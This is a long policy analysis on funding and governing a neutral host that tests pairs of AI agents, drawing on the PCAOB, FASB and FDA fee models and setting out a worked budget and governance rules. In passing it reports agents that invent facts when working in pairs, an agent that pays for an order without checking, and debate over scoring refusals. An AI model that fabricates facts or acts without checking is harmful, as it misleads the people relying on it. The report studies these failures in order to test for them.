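The same strand offers some guidance on limiting token use. Agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half of the easier benchmark's tasks, so a single run is weak evidence about any one task. But overall uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after five attempts, and the agents gained almost nothing from using more than a million tokens on a task. At ten attempts and 2.5 million tokens each, the 119 tasks could use up to about 3 billion tokens per model. Five attempts at a million tokens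 each would cut this limit to about 0.6 billion. Newer agents may make better use of long runs, so a host would have to measure this again.

The network took 20 months from its founding to agree on general methods. Its first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping records (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Guidance on agents is to come next. Smaller groups can move faster. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a follow-up that Singapore and South Korea have already run on whether agents leak data in customer service and office work. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold material that could help an attacker,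 and a host could adopt this rule as it stands.

### A host tied to one state

Foreign developers have reason to be wary of a host that belongs to one government. In February 2026 NIST described CAISI's work in the network as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese developer such as Alibaba would struggle to see a laboratory with that mission as neutral. The FCC similarly distrusts laboratories in China. Sending an unreleased agent to such a host would also reveal it to a rival state.

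Sharing control among several states reduces this problem, as it did for Euro NCAP. The network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name at its San Diego meeting in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). But China is not a member, and the United States did not take part in the agent tests, which shows how easily a government can skip a round. Burnham wants the G20, which includes both countries, to reach a deal on AI in 2027. A host under such a deal would need funding that continued even when its members were in dispute. The joint exercises didn't need this because each institute covered its own costs.

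## Levies: compulsory payments by a whole industry

A levy could fund test laboratories. Payment is compulsory, so a firm that dislikes its test results cannot withhold its share. The laboratories also do not have to compete with hospitals and schools for tax revenue.

### How a levy works

The designers of a levy must decide which firms pay, what each firm's share of the cost depends on, how high the total is, who approves it and what happens to a firm that refuses to pay. One example is the fee that funds the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors.

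The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* divides listed companies into classes, the main one being companies with a stock-market value above $75 million. The original proposal, which appears in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking*, set that threshold at $25 million. Brokers and dealers generally pay if they have more than $5 million in net capital. Thresholds like these spare small firms and save the regulator from collecting trivial sums.

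The base is the quantity that determines each firm's share. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as it appears in Justia's *2021 US Code*, the base is a company's average stock-market value over the previous twelve months. If B is the total to collect from companies, v is one company's value and V is the value of all paying companies together, the company owes

B × v / V

For 2026, the total levy, B, is $280.3 million. If the paying companies were together worth $60 trillion, a company worth $600 billion would owe about $2.8 million, and one worth $600 million would owe about $2,800.

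Under this formula, the regulator's budget is set first and then divided among the companies, so a fall in share prices does not reduce the regulator's income. The alternative is to fix a rate, such as 0.05 per cent of spending, and let the income rise and fall with the industry's spending. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, approves its budget and fee every year, and the fee may not exceed the expenses that the law allows the board to recover.

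If a company refuses to pay, the board may report it to the SEC, according to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. A more practical sanction, dating from 2003, bars an auditor from giving a company a clean opinion without first determining that it owes no overdue fee. PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Accounting Support Fee Rules* describes this as the most controversial part of the proposal, because it involved auditing firms in collecting the money. The sanction works because a listed company needs a clean opinion far more than it needs to save the fee.

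Suppose ten AI developers each pay $2 million towards a $20 million test budget. In a voluntary association, a developer that leaves takes a tenth of the income with it. Under a levy that divides a fixed budget, a developer cannot leave, and if one went out of business the other nine would pay about $2.2 million each. In the inequality D + R > p × L, R (the future business that a strict tester could lose) is therefore zero for any single firm, provided that the firm does not choose the tester. But if all ten developers persuade the legislature to halve the budget, the host loses $10 million. They can also bargain together over what the money buys, such as quicker tests.

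The choice of base determines which firms pay most. The table divides the same $20 million among three hypothetical developers. The first is a conglomerate with many businesses besides AI, a stock-market value of $3,000 billion, AI revenue of $20 billion and 40 per cent of the computing. The second is a large AI specialist with a stock-market value of $900 billion, AI revenue of $55 billion and 40 per cent of the computing. The third is a newcomer that trains big models but sells little, with a stock-market value of $100 billion, AI revenue of $5 billion and 20 per cent of the computing.

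| Base | Conglomerate | Specialist | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market value | $15.0m | $4.5m | $0.5m |
| AI revenue | $5.0m | $13.75m | $1.25m |
| Computing used | $8.0m | $8.0m | $4.0m |

Market value is easy to look up for listed companies, but a levy based on it would charge conglomerates for businesses unrelated to AI. AI revenue is harder to separate out when a company bundles AI with other products. Computing use is the base closest to the source of the risk, but it has to be measured, and a levy on it would weigh heavily on newcomers. A charge per agent tested would be simple, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer agents. Profit would be a poor base because AI developers often make losses. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, caps a large online platform's supervision fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss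 pays nothing.

### Accounting standards and the end of donations

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, has written the accounting rules for American companies since 1973. For almost thirty years it relied on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. The contributing companies also had to follow the rules.

Some donors hoped for something in return. In early 2001 Enron, whose accounting fraud came to light later that year, was considering a $500,000 gift to the body that writes international accounting standards. Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the gift would give the company access to the trustees, according to an email from its auditor at Arthur Andersen that emerged in a Senate inquiry.

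The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, replaced the donations with a compulsory fee. The text on CustomsMobile gives the aim as "an independent, stable source of funding". In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million to the FASB, according to CFO Dive (2026), or about $4,900 each on average. The FASB's 2026 fees are about $29 million, which is 11 per cent below the previous year's $32.8 million and a little over half of its $55.3 million budget.

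The levy may have helped the FASB withstand pressure from companies over stock options. In the early 1990s, the board wanted companies to count options given to staff as an expense, which would have cut their reported profits. Companies campaigned against the idea, the Senate passed a non-binding resolution against it by 88 votes to 9 in 1994, and the board settled for requiring disclosure. It tried again in 2004, after the levy had begun. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to restrict the new rule, but the board went ahead. Angry companies could no longer cut their contributions. However, the Enron scandal had also made Congress and the public much less sympathetic to companies, so the levy cannot fully explain the different outcome.

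### The PCAOB and its annual budget

The same act created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Its funding comes from a compulsory fee but is not fully secure, because the SEC controls the total.

The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the budget cycle. In March 2025 the PCAOB outlined its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with budgetary guidance. The PCAOB then sent a preliminary budget, which SEC staff examined in a series of meetings. In November the SEC responded with a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. The SEC therefore had two chances to shape the budget before the PCAOB voted on it.

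The PCAOB's approved 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). The fee fell by more than 18 per cent, to $306 million, of which brokers and dealers pay $25.7 million. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that the PCAOB expected to shrink from 864 staff to 817 during the year. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the FASB's smaller cut looked like ordinary cost-cutting, but that the SEC wanted the PCAOB to "do less with less". Both bodies draw on the same kind of fee, so the levy itself does not explain why the PCAOB's cut was so much larger.

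Federal budget rules also apply to the money, even though it does not come from taxpayers. The White House budget office treats the PCAOB's budget as subject to sequestration, a system of automatic spending cuts. The PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, although it could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025.

Industry can influence the PCAOB without affecting its income. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed that auditors do more to detect clients' lawbreaking, but it shelved the plan after an industry backlash, CFO Dive reported. In August 2026 it was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Nothing links the closure to pressure from companies, but the office represented investors, whom audits exist to protect.

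Congress has twice considered abolishing the PCAOB. In 2025 House Republicans included the proposal in a large budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The House version would have ended the levy and moved the work to the SEC at taxpayers' expense. CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, told senators that the claimed saving to the federal budget was a "contrivance". On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian decided that the provision fell under the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary matters out of bills that can pass by a simple majority. Flook (2025) explained in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that the plan then needed 60 votes, which it had almost no chance of getting.

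The second attempt is a separate bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 28 votes to 23 (Lofchie, *House Financial Services Committee Advances Bills to Restructure SEC*). It has been on the House calendar since 3 September 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. According to Rep. Ann Wagner's *Section-by-Section*, the bill would close the PCAOB, an independent board, after two years and give its work to a new SEC office. Companies would keep paying the fee, but the SEC would set the office's budget directly.

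This bill would give no company the power to withhold money, so R would stay at zero. The inspectors would still be less independent, because they would work inside an agency whose chairman the president appoints. A levy for AI tests could fund either kind of body, so the law would have to specify who approves the budget as carefully as who pays.

### Drug makers' fees and faster reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale, has charged drug makers fees since 1992. Congress acted "amid long backlogs and unpredictable timelines", according to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. Makers agreed to pay, and the FDA agreed to meet performance goals, most of them deadlines. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports that in 2025 an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million, plus a yearly fee of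 just over $400,000. About half of the FDA's budget comes from its various user fees.

A maker pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it, so D is zero. The maker also cannot go to another agency for approval to sell in the United States. In these respects the FDA is far better protected than a laboratory or a notified body. But its authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it each time, most recently in 2022, after the FDA and industry had agreed on the fees and goals for the next period. If Congress did not renew it, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so it needs an agreement that industry will support in Congress.

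The fees did speed up reviews. Congress's investigative office, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found little change in the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which was 3.1 per cent for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees took effect and 3.5 per cent for those approved in the eight years afterwards, a difference of one or two drugs.

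Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the team corrected them but stood by the conclusion. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2017, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of later safety problems as the others, but drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer.

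Speed alone therefore does not seem to be the problem. A quick review may mean that the evidence was clear, while a decision just before the deadline may mean that reviewers ran out of time on a difficult case. Difficult cases may also take longer and be riskier regardless of the deadline, and these comparisons cannot fully separate the two explanations. Even if the deadlines did some harm, faster access also saved lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra harm from unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

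The bargain also barred the FDA, for the first ten years, from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after they went on sale. Makers wanted to pay for approvals, and patients had a greater interest than makers in the monitoring.

The current round of talks, for 2028 to 2032, shows how close the FDA and industry become. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 meetings with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups and other outsiders. Most of the industry meetings were of small working groups, so the count exaggerates the imbalance, but companies clearly got far more of the agency's time. Minutes of a finance session in March (FDA, 2026) list eight officials and seven industry representatives, including some from Vertex, Bayer and Alkermes. When the agency outlined the agreement to consumer groups in April, they raised concerns about public health, transparency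 and independent researchers' access to data.

The technical talks were over by May, and the FDA published the proposed terms on 14 August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that they cover much more than deadlines. The FDA would give priority to questions about the design of a drug's main trial, hold new meetings about faults in factories, and hire an outsider to study why some drugs fail their first review. It could also extend a deadline once, by three months, when a company answers an inspector's findings, which might relieve some of the pressure to decide at the last moment. The list of promises tends to get longer in each round, and the previous agreement ran to 71 pages, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII’s Big Commitments*.

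The government has aims of its own in these talks. Under the proposal, the application fee would fall by half if the data included an early-stage trial in the United States, and only American companies could claim the small-business waiver. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the FDA had proposed what it called "America First" fee incentives, which were one of two major issues in the steering committee's later meetings. A discount for local trials does not make a drug safer or a review more accurate. If a single country ran a levy for AI tests, foreign developers could expect similar treatment.

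The industry association BIO (2026) has promised to work with Congress on renewal. Congress must pass the new law before the current one expires on 30 September 2027, and it may still change the terms (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Developers of AI agents would probably ask for deadlines too, because they release new versions every few months and a late test delays a launch. A host could promise quick results but let its test team extend the deadline in difficult cases without asking the developer. It could also publish its error rate from repeat tests next to its average turnaround time, so that readers could see whether it was rushing tests.

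### An assessment fund for AI

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. The leading AI companies would pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. At the time, they put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compared this with what S&P 500 companies pay for audits.

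Those sums are already out of date. The table applies the same rate, a $5 million contribution for every $10 billion of spending, to the forecasts three companies gave early in 2026.

| Company | Forecast capital spending for 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200bn | $100m |
| Alphabet | $175bn to $185bn | $87.5m to $92.5m |
| Meta | $115bn to $135bn | $57.5m to $67.5m |

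These figures are upper limits, because the forecasts include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Even so, three companies could owe $245 million to $260 million, not far below the PCAOB's entire fee. At AVERI's planned staff costs, that would pay for more than 500 people, probably more qualified assessors than the fund could find. A fixed rate can raise too much because the cost of testing need not grow as fast as the cost of data centres, and a fund with far more money than it can spend well gives the payers a reason to demand a cut. Setting a budget first and dividing it among the payers, as the PCAOB does, would avoid this.

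A levy based on capital spending would also miss some of the developers that most need testing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which record the data centres as their own capital spending. Amazon would therefore pay the levy on data centres that Anthropic uses, while Anthropic might pay little. Basing the levy on the computing a developer uses, whether owned or rented, would correct this.

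Koivula and Tlaie propose a simple rate with more detailed rules for governance. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to qualify, and would rotate off a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding.

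Paying assigned testers from a pool worked well in Gujarat, but the plants there had to accept the assignment. Koivula and Tlaie say that companies "should" pay but do not propose a law requiring it. Without one, a company that disliked an assessment could stop contributing, and the fund could rely only on its contracts. The forum's role adds another risk because the developers would help write the founding rules before any independent manager took over.

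### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee AI auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer picked their own. An industry fee would fund the system, but developers would choose whether to take part.

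An opt-in fee can fail because each developer that stays out raises the fee for the rest. Suppose ten developers share a $20 million budget equally and the four that expect the worst results stay out. The other six then pay about $3.3 million each instead of $2 million, which gives the one expecting the next-worst results a reason to leave too. To keep members, the scheme would need to offer a benefit that outweighs the fee and the risk of a bad report. Government contracts open only to members or lower insurance premiums might be enough.

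Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They also think Congress needs to ensure that agencies can still play a meaningful part in overseeing the auditors. But the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, and the PCAOB's experience suggests that such a body can lose staff and budget when an administration wants less supervision. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for officials to manipulate than choosing them case by case, but it would not stop budget cuts from reducing the number of audits.

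For now, developers are moving towards separate contracts with auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Once auditors have these clients, they may oppose a pool that takes over the assignments, because they could lose fees.

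The Illinois audit law already does part of what a levy requires by defining who must pay for audits and making the expense compulsory. If the state let a common fund collect the money and choose the auditor, the same companies would still pay, but none of them could reward or punish the auditor.

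## A worked budget and governance plan for a neutral host of AI agent tests

How much money a host needs partly determines how much it depends on any one payer. The illustrative plan below uses prices from published sources, but its quantities are assumptions that a real host would have to revise.

### What it costs to test 28 pairs

If eight developers each enter one agent, each agent has seven possible partners. Counting every pair once gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. With n developers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

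The host runs each pair through 40 scenarios, 20 times each. The agents swap roles after ten runs, because an agent that sends clear signals may be bad at reading them. Hayler and colleagues average their scores over both roles for the same reason. With 28 pairs, one round of tests takes 28 × 40 × 20 = 22,400 runs.

Published costs per run vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, or $1.84 per run. Newer models cost more. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in September that an average task on its index cost $3.26 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at their highest settings. On a later version of the index, Astra's average was $6.24 at the same price per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.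 Long office tasks cost $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). One run of the long simulation in *FutureSim* (2026) cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another.

At an assumed $5 per agent per run, a two-agent run costs $10 and a round costs $224,000. Repeating a fifth of the runs as back-checks adds $44,800 per round, so four rounds a year cost about $1.08 million.

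Holding a round every quarter is cheaper than testing each new version on release. If each of the eight developers releases four versions a year, testing every version against the other seven agents takes 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 pair tests. Four quarterly rounds take 112, because each test covers the latest version of both agents. But a new version can be on sale for up to three months before anyone tests it with the others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had replaced it by November, so a quarterly schedule could miss some versions.

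Staff cost far more than running the models. METR's job advertisements offer $286,000 to $503,000 a year for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and $402,048 to $578,583 for a *Chief Information Security Officer*. The table uses the midpoints and adds 25 per cent for benefits and payroll taxes.

| Yearly expense | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | 89,600 runs at $10 | 0.90 |
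| Back-check runs | A fifth of the above | 0.18 |
| Host's staff | Eight testers, two security staff, three managers on salaries of $270,000 | 6.18 |
| Outside team for back-checks | Two testers | 0.99 |
| Reviewers of failures | Three people for half an hour on each of 1,344 failures, at $150 an hour | 0.30 |
| Secure equipment and outside security tests | Assumption | 0.60 |
| Offices, insurance, legal work, accounts | Assumption | 0.85 |
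| Total | | 10.00 |

The 1,344 failures are 5 per cent of the failures expected if 30 per cent of runs fail. Salaries would be lower outside the San Francisco area, and a university could run the tests for much less.

Because model use takes up only about a tenth of the budget, the host could pay list prices and refuse developers' free credits, which METR could not easily have done in its inquiry at OpenAI. This depends on the scenarios being fairly short. If model use costs $20 per agent, the total budget rises to $13.2 million. At $100 per agent, model use alone would cost $21.5 million, so the host could afford only a few simulations as long as those in *FutureSim*.

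### How the cost grows

Each pair costs $49,200 a year in model use and reviewers' time. In this example, the other $8.62 million does not change with the number of developers who take part.

| Developers | Pairs | Total, $ million | Per developer, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8.92 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.00 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 120 | 14.53 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 276 | 22.20 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 496 | 33.02 | 1.03 |

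At first, each new member lowers the cost per developer by sharing the fixed costs. But each one also adds a pair with every existing member, so the ninth developer adds eight pairs and the seventeenth adds sixteen. As a result, the cost per developer starts to rise at about 19 members, or at about ten if each agent cost $20 per run. The table understates the cost of large hosts, because 13 people could hardly handle 496 pairs.

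The host could test fewer scenarios. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a method that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30 and 70 per cent. This cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks the agents in nearly the same order. A safety test has a different purpose, though. A scenario that agents pass 98 per cent of the time does little to rank them, but the 2 per cent of attempts that fail may include the most harmful failures.

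### When both suspects are paying

When two agents fail together, the host has to say which one is at fault, and both developers may be paying the host. A laboratory that tests a toaster has only one client whose product can fail.

Suppose developer A's agent gives developer B's agent the wrong delivery date, and B's agent pays for the order without checking. Correcting either step would have prevented the loss. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the convention of blaming the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so A is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a later agent if its job included catching the mistake, so B is at fault if the scenario gave its agent that job. The verdict therefore depends on how the host words its blame rule and assigns duties in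 the scenario, which it does before either agent acts.

Human experts often disagree too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three screened specialists mark the faulty steps in 289 logs of agent teams. They differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper treats several answers as valid and ranks each step by the share of specialists who marked it. A host could likewise report that two of three reviewers blamed B's agent, which tells readers more than the verdict alone.

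Full logs make it easier to find which part of a system caused a failure. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures and compared automatic methods of doing this. With complete logs, including the instructions and messages each agent had received, the best method that worked from logs alone named the right part 66 per cent of the time and the exact step 30 per cent of the time. Without those inputs or the details of the system's set-up, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Newer models probably do better than the ones Chen and colleagues used, but a reviewer who cannot see what an agent was told will still have to guess in some cases. The host would therefore need full logs from both developers, who may regard their agents' instructions as trade secrets.

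Comparing an agent's results across all its partners avoids some of these arguments. Suppose A's and B's agents fail in 40 per cent of their runs together. If A's agent fails in 12 per cent of runs with its six other partners and B's fails in 38 per cent with its other partners, B's agent is more likely to be the cause. If both fail only 12 per cent of the time with others, the problem is the combination. The host should also run each agent alone on tasks that one agent can finish, to show whether it lacks the ability or fails only when working with a partner. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used only tasks that a model could solve alone, and pairs still did worse, partly because agents invented facts that neither of them had stated.

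Averages across partners can be unfair to a minority, however. Suppose five of the eight agents in the light game use "on" for cat and three use it for dog. An agent in the larger group clashes with three of its seven partners (43 per cent), while one in the smaller group clashes with five (71 per cent), though its signalling code is just as good. A developer allowed to enter several agents built on the same model could make its own habits the majority.

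The host's financial incentive to favour one developer over another depends on how unequal their payments are. If developer A pays 40 per cent of the budget and developer B pays 2 per cent, blaming A's agent puts twenty times as much income at risk as blaming B's. With equal payments, the host has no financial reason to prefer either, but it can please both by blaming the scenario or finding nobody at fault. Such findings are sometimes correct, so evasive ones are hard to spot. As a check, the host could publish how often it blames neither agent, with separate figures for pairs whose developers both pay and pairs that include an agent whose developer pays nothing.

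### How the test rules can favour the largest payer

A host can also favour a payer before any agent fails, through settings that look technical. Artificial Analysis found in September that GPT-6 Astra produced about 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 about 78,000, for the same overall score. A limit of 50,000 tokens per task would barely affect Astra but cut off much of Fable's work. With other pairs of models, a time limit could instead favour the one that uses more tokens.

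The wording of a scenario can also change what a model chooses. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, GPT models chose the safe option more often. The small Qwen3-14B model chose it less often, and less still when the description was in German. The payoffs were the same in every version. A host could divide its 20 runs among several wordings and languages. This would cost little extra but make each result less precise.

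Safeguards raise a similar question about how to score refusals. When Claude Fable 5 declined a request, a less capable Claude model could answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted those answers and dropped significantly when they treated refusals as failures. Anthropic would want a host to use the first rule and its rivals the second, and there are decent arguments for both.

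The most valuable setting may be the reference protocol, the message format and shared rules that every agent must follow during the tests. If the host adopts the format that the largest developer already uses, only the other developers have to change their agents. Hayler and colleagues found that a computer search could produce better coordination principles than people wrote by hand. Drafting the rules this way would not guarantee neutrality, because a search that mostly used one developer's model would tend to find wording that suits that model.

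Developers might also see the scenarios in advance, because a host that runs an agent on the developer's servers sends the scenarios there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed its private questions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable models still require 30 days' retention by default, though eligible customers can get an exemption for now. The host would need such an exemption in every developer's contract or have to write new scenarios for each round.

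### Three ways to raise $10 million

Suppose the eight developers' shares of their combined AI revenue are 40, 25, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 per cent. The host could charge equal dues, charge dues in proportion to revenue, or combine a $7.5 million levy based on revenue with a $1.5 million public grant and entry fees of $125,000 per developer.

Suppose the host keeps a reserve of $5 million, half a year's budget. If a payer leaves and nobody replaces it, then

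years covered = reserve ÷ share lost

with both measured as fractions of the yearly budget.

| | Equal dues | Dues by revenue | Levy, grant and entry fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer pays | $1.25m (12.5%) | $4.0m (40%) | $3.125m (31%) |
| Smallest developer pays | $1.25m | $0.2m | $0.275m |
| Largest share that one payer can withdraw | 12.5% | 40% | 15%, the grant |
| Years the reserve would cover | 4 | 1.25 | 3.3 |

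Setting dues by revenue is fairest to small firms but riskiest for the host. If the largest developer left, the host would have 15 months to replace that income. If the other seven developers made up the full amount, their dues would rise by two-thirds.

Under equal dues, the host could survive any single departure for four years. But a start-up would pay as much as the largest company, and many start-ups would not join.

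In the mixed scheme, a developer that leaves removes only its entry fee, which is 1.25 per cent of the budget. The main funding risk now comes from the government. If it ended the grant, the reserve would last 3.3 years. If it halved the levy instead, the reserve would last 16 months, and if it ended both, less than seven months. Having different governments control the levy and the grant would be safer but harder to arrange.

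The financial loss would be slightly smaller than these figures, because a developer's departure also saves the cost of testing its seven pairs, about $344,000 a year. The departure would do more harm to the tests. It would remove seven of the 28 pairs, a quarter of the programme, and no reserve can replace the missing agent.

Raising the reserve through a 10 per cent surcharge on the budget would take five years, so the host would be weakest when it was new and had no reputation to lose. A founding grant would solve this if the donor had no stake in the results.

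### Rules for the host

Each rule in the table prevents a particular failure and has a price.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No payer supplies more than 15% of the budget in money it can withdraw | The host cannot afford to offend its largest payer | Small developers pay more, or the budget shrinks |
| Developers promise money and agents for three years | A developer leaves after a bad result | Young firms may be unable to promise so far ahead |
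| Payers have no vote on scenarios or results | Payers reject the tests they would fail | The host loses some of its best-informed advice |
| The host draws test teams at random | Developers court a lenient team | The host needs several teams able to do every test |
| An outside body repeats a fifth of the runs | Careless or invented results go unnoticed | $1.17m a year |
| The host publishes 60 days after sending the results to the developers, without needing consent | A developer buries a bad result | Developers may hold back unreleased agents |
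| Developers who cannot pay get free places | The tests cover only rich firms' agents | $0.84m a year for two places |
| The host publishes its accounts, with free credits at list price | Payers hide their support | Developers reveal discounts they would rather keep private |

The cap is hard to combine with dues based on revenue. If it is applied to the eight developers above, the five largest each pay 15 per cent of the budget, and the smallest developer's dues rise from $0.2 million to about $0.56 million. The cap requires at least seven payers, because six at 15 per cent cover only 90 per cent of the budget. If two developers left, the host would have to cut its spending or exceed the cap. The levy is outside the cap because a company cannot withdraw it, but a public grant counts towards it.

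A developer that supplies 15 per cent of the budget would keep paying through its three years' notice, and the reserve would then cover its share for another 3.3 years. The developer must promise to keep supplying its agent as well as its money. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind the same connection without notice, so the contract should also forbid this.

If payers cannot choose the scenarios, a panel could do so, made up of companies that use agents, people affected by agents they did not choose to use, and researchers with no recent income from a developer. Developers could send the panel written comments, which the host would publish. Limiting developers to comments would lose some expertise, since they know best how their agents fail. No way of appointing the panel is perfect. Governments would bring their own interests to the appointments, and a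 panel that picked its own successors might become insular.

Gujarat kept random assignment but dropped the back-checks. In this budget, back-checks cost about 12 per cent of the total, mostly for the outside team, so they would be an obvious place to cut when money is short. The host's founding rules should set a minimum for them.

The 60 days before publication give developers time to correct factual errors and repair dangerous faults. After that, the host could withhold details of any unrepaired weakness that criminals might exploit, but should still say that it exists. The host would publish developers' replies beside the findings.

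The free places matter for accuracy as well as fairness. If the tests included only the richest firms' agents, the host would judge all other agents by the habits those agents share. Two more agents add 17 pairs at $49,200 each, which gives the $0.84 million in the table. The host would need a clear test of who cannot pay, such as a revenue limit, or firms that could pay would claim they couldn't.

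### If the large developers stay away

A large developer might refuse these terms. It would pay up to $1.5 million a year to a body it could not influence, which might then tell its customers that its agent cancels other people's jobs. The host could not compete on price, because the developer could run its own seven pairs for about $270,000 a year in model use. But the host can offer a result that customers of the developer's rivals will believe, which the developer cannot produce itself. Such a result is worth paying for only if buyers, insurers or governments ask to see it.

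In the meantime, the host could build an agent on a released model and test it without the developer's help, provided that the terms of service allowed it. Anyone can buy access to many leading models, and the budget already assumes list prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Without the developer's logs and usual tools, though, the host's verdicts on blame would be less reliable, and the developer could fairly complain that the host had not tested its real product. Some developers might join just to make sure that it did.

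A new host would be under pressure to relax its rules to get its first large member, probably starting with its right to publish results. A safer concession is a private rehearsal that uses only scenarios that are already public. Developers could find embarrassing faults before the published round without seeing its questions. The host should still publish how many rehearsals each developer had, since a company that rehearsed 27 times would have learned a lot about how the host scores.
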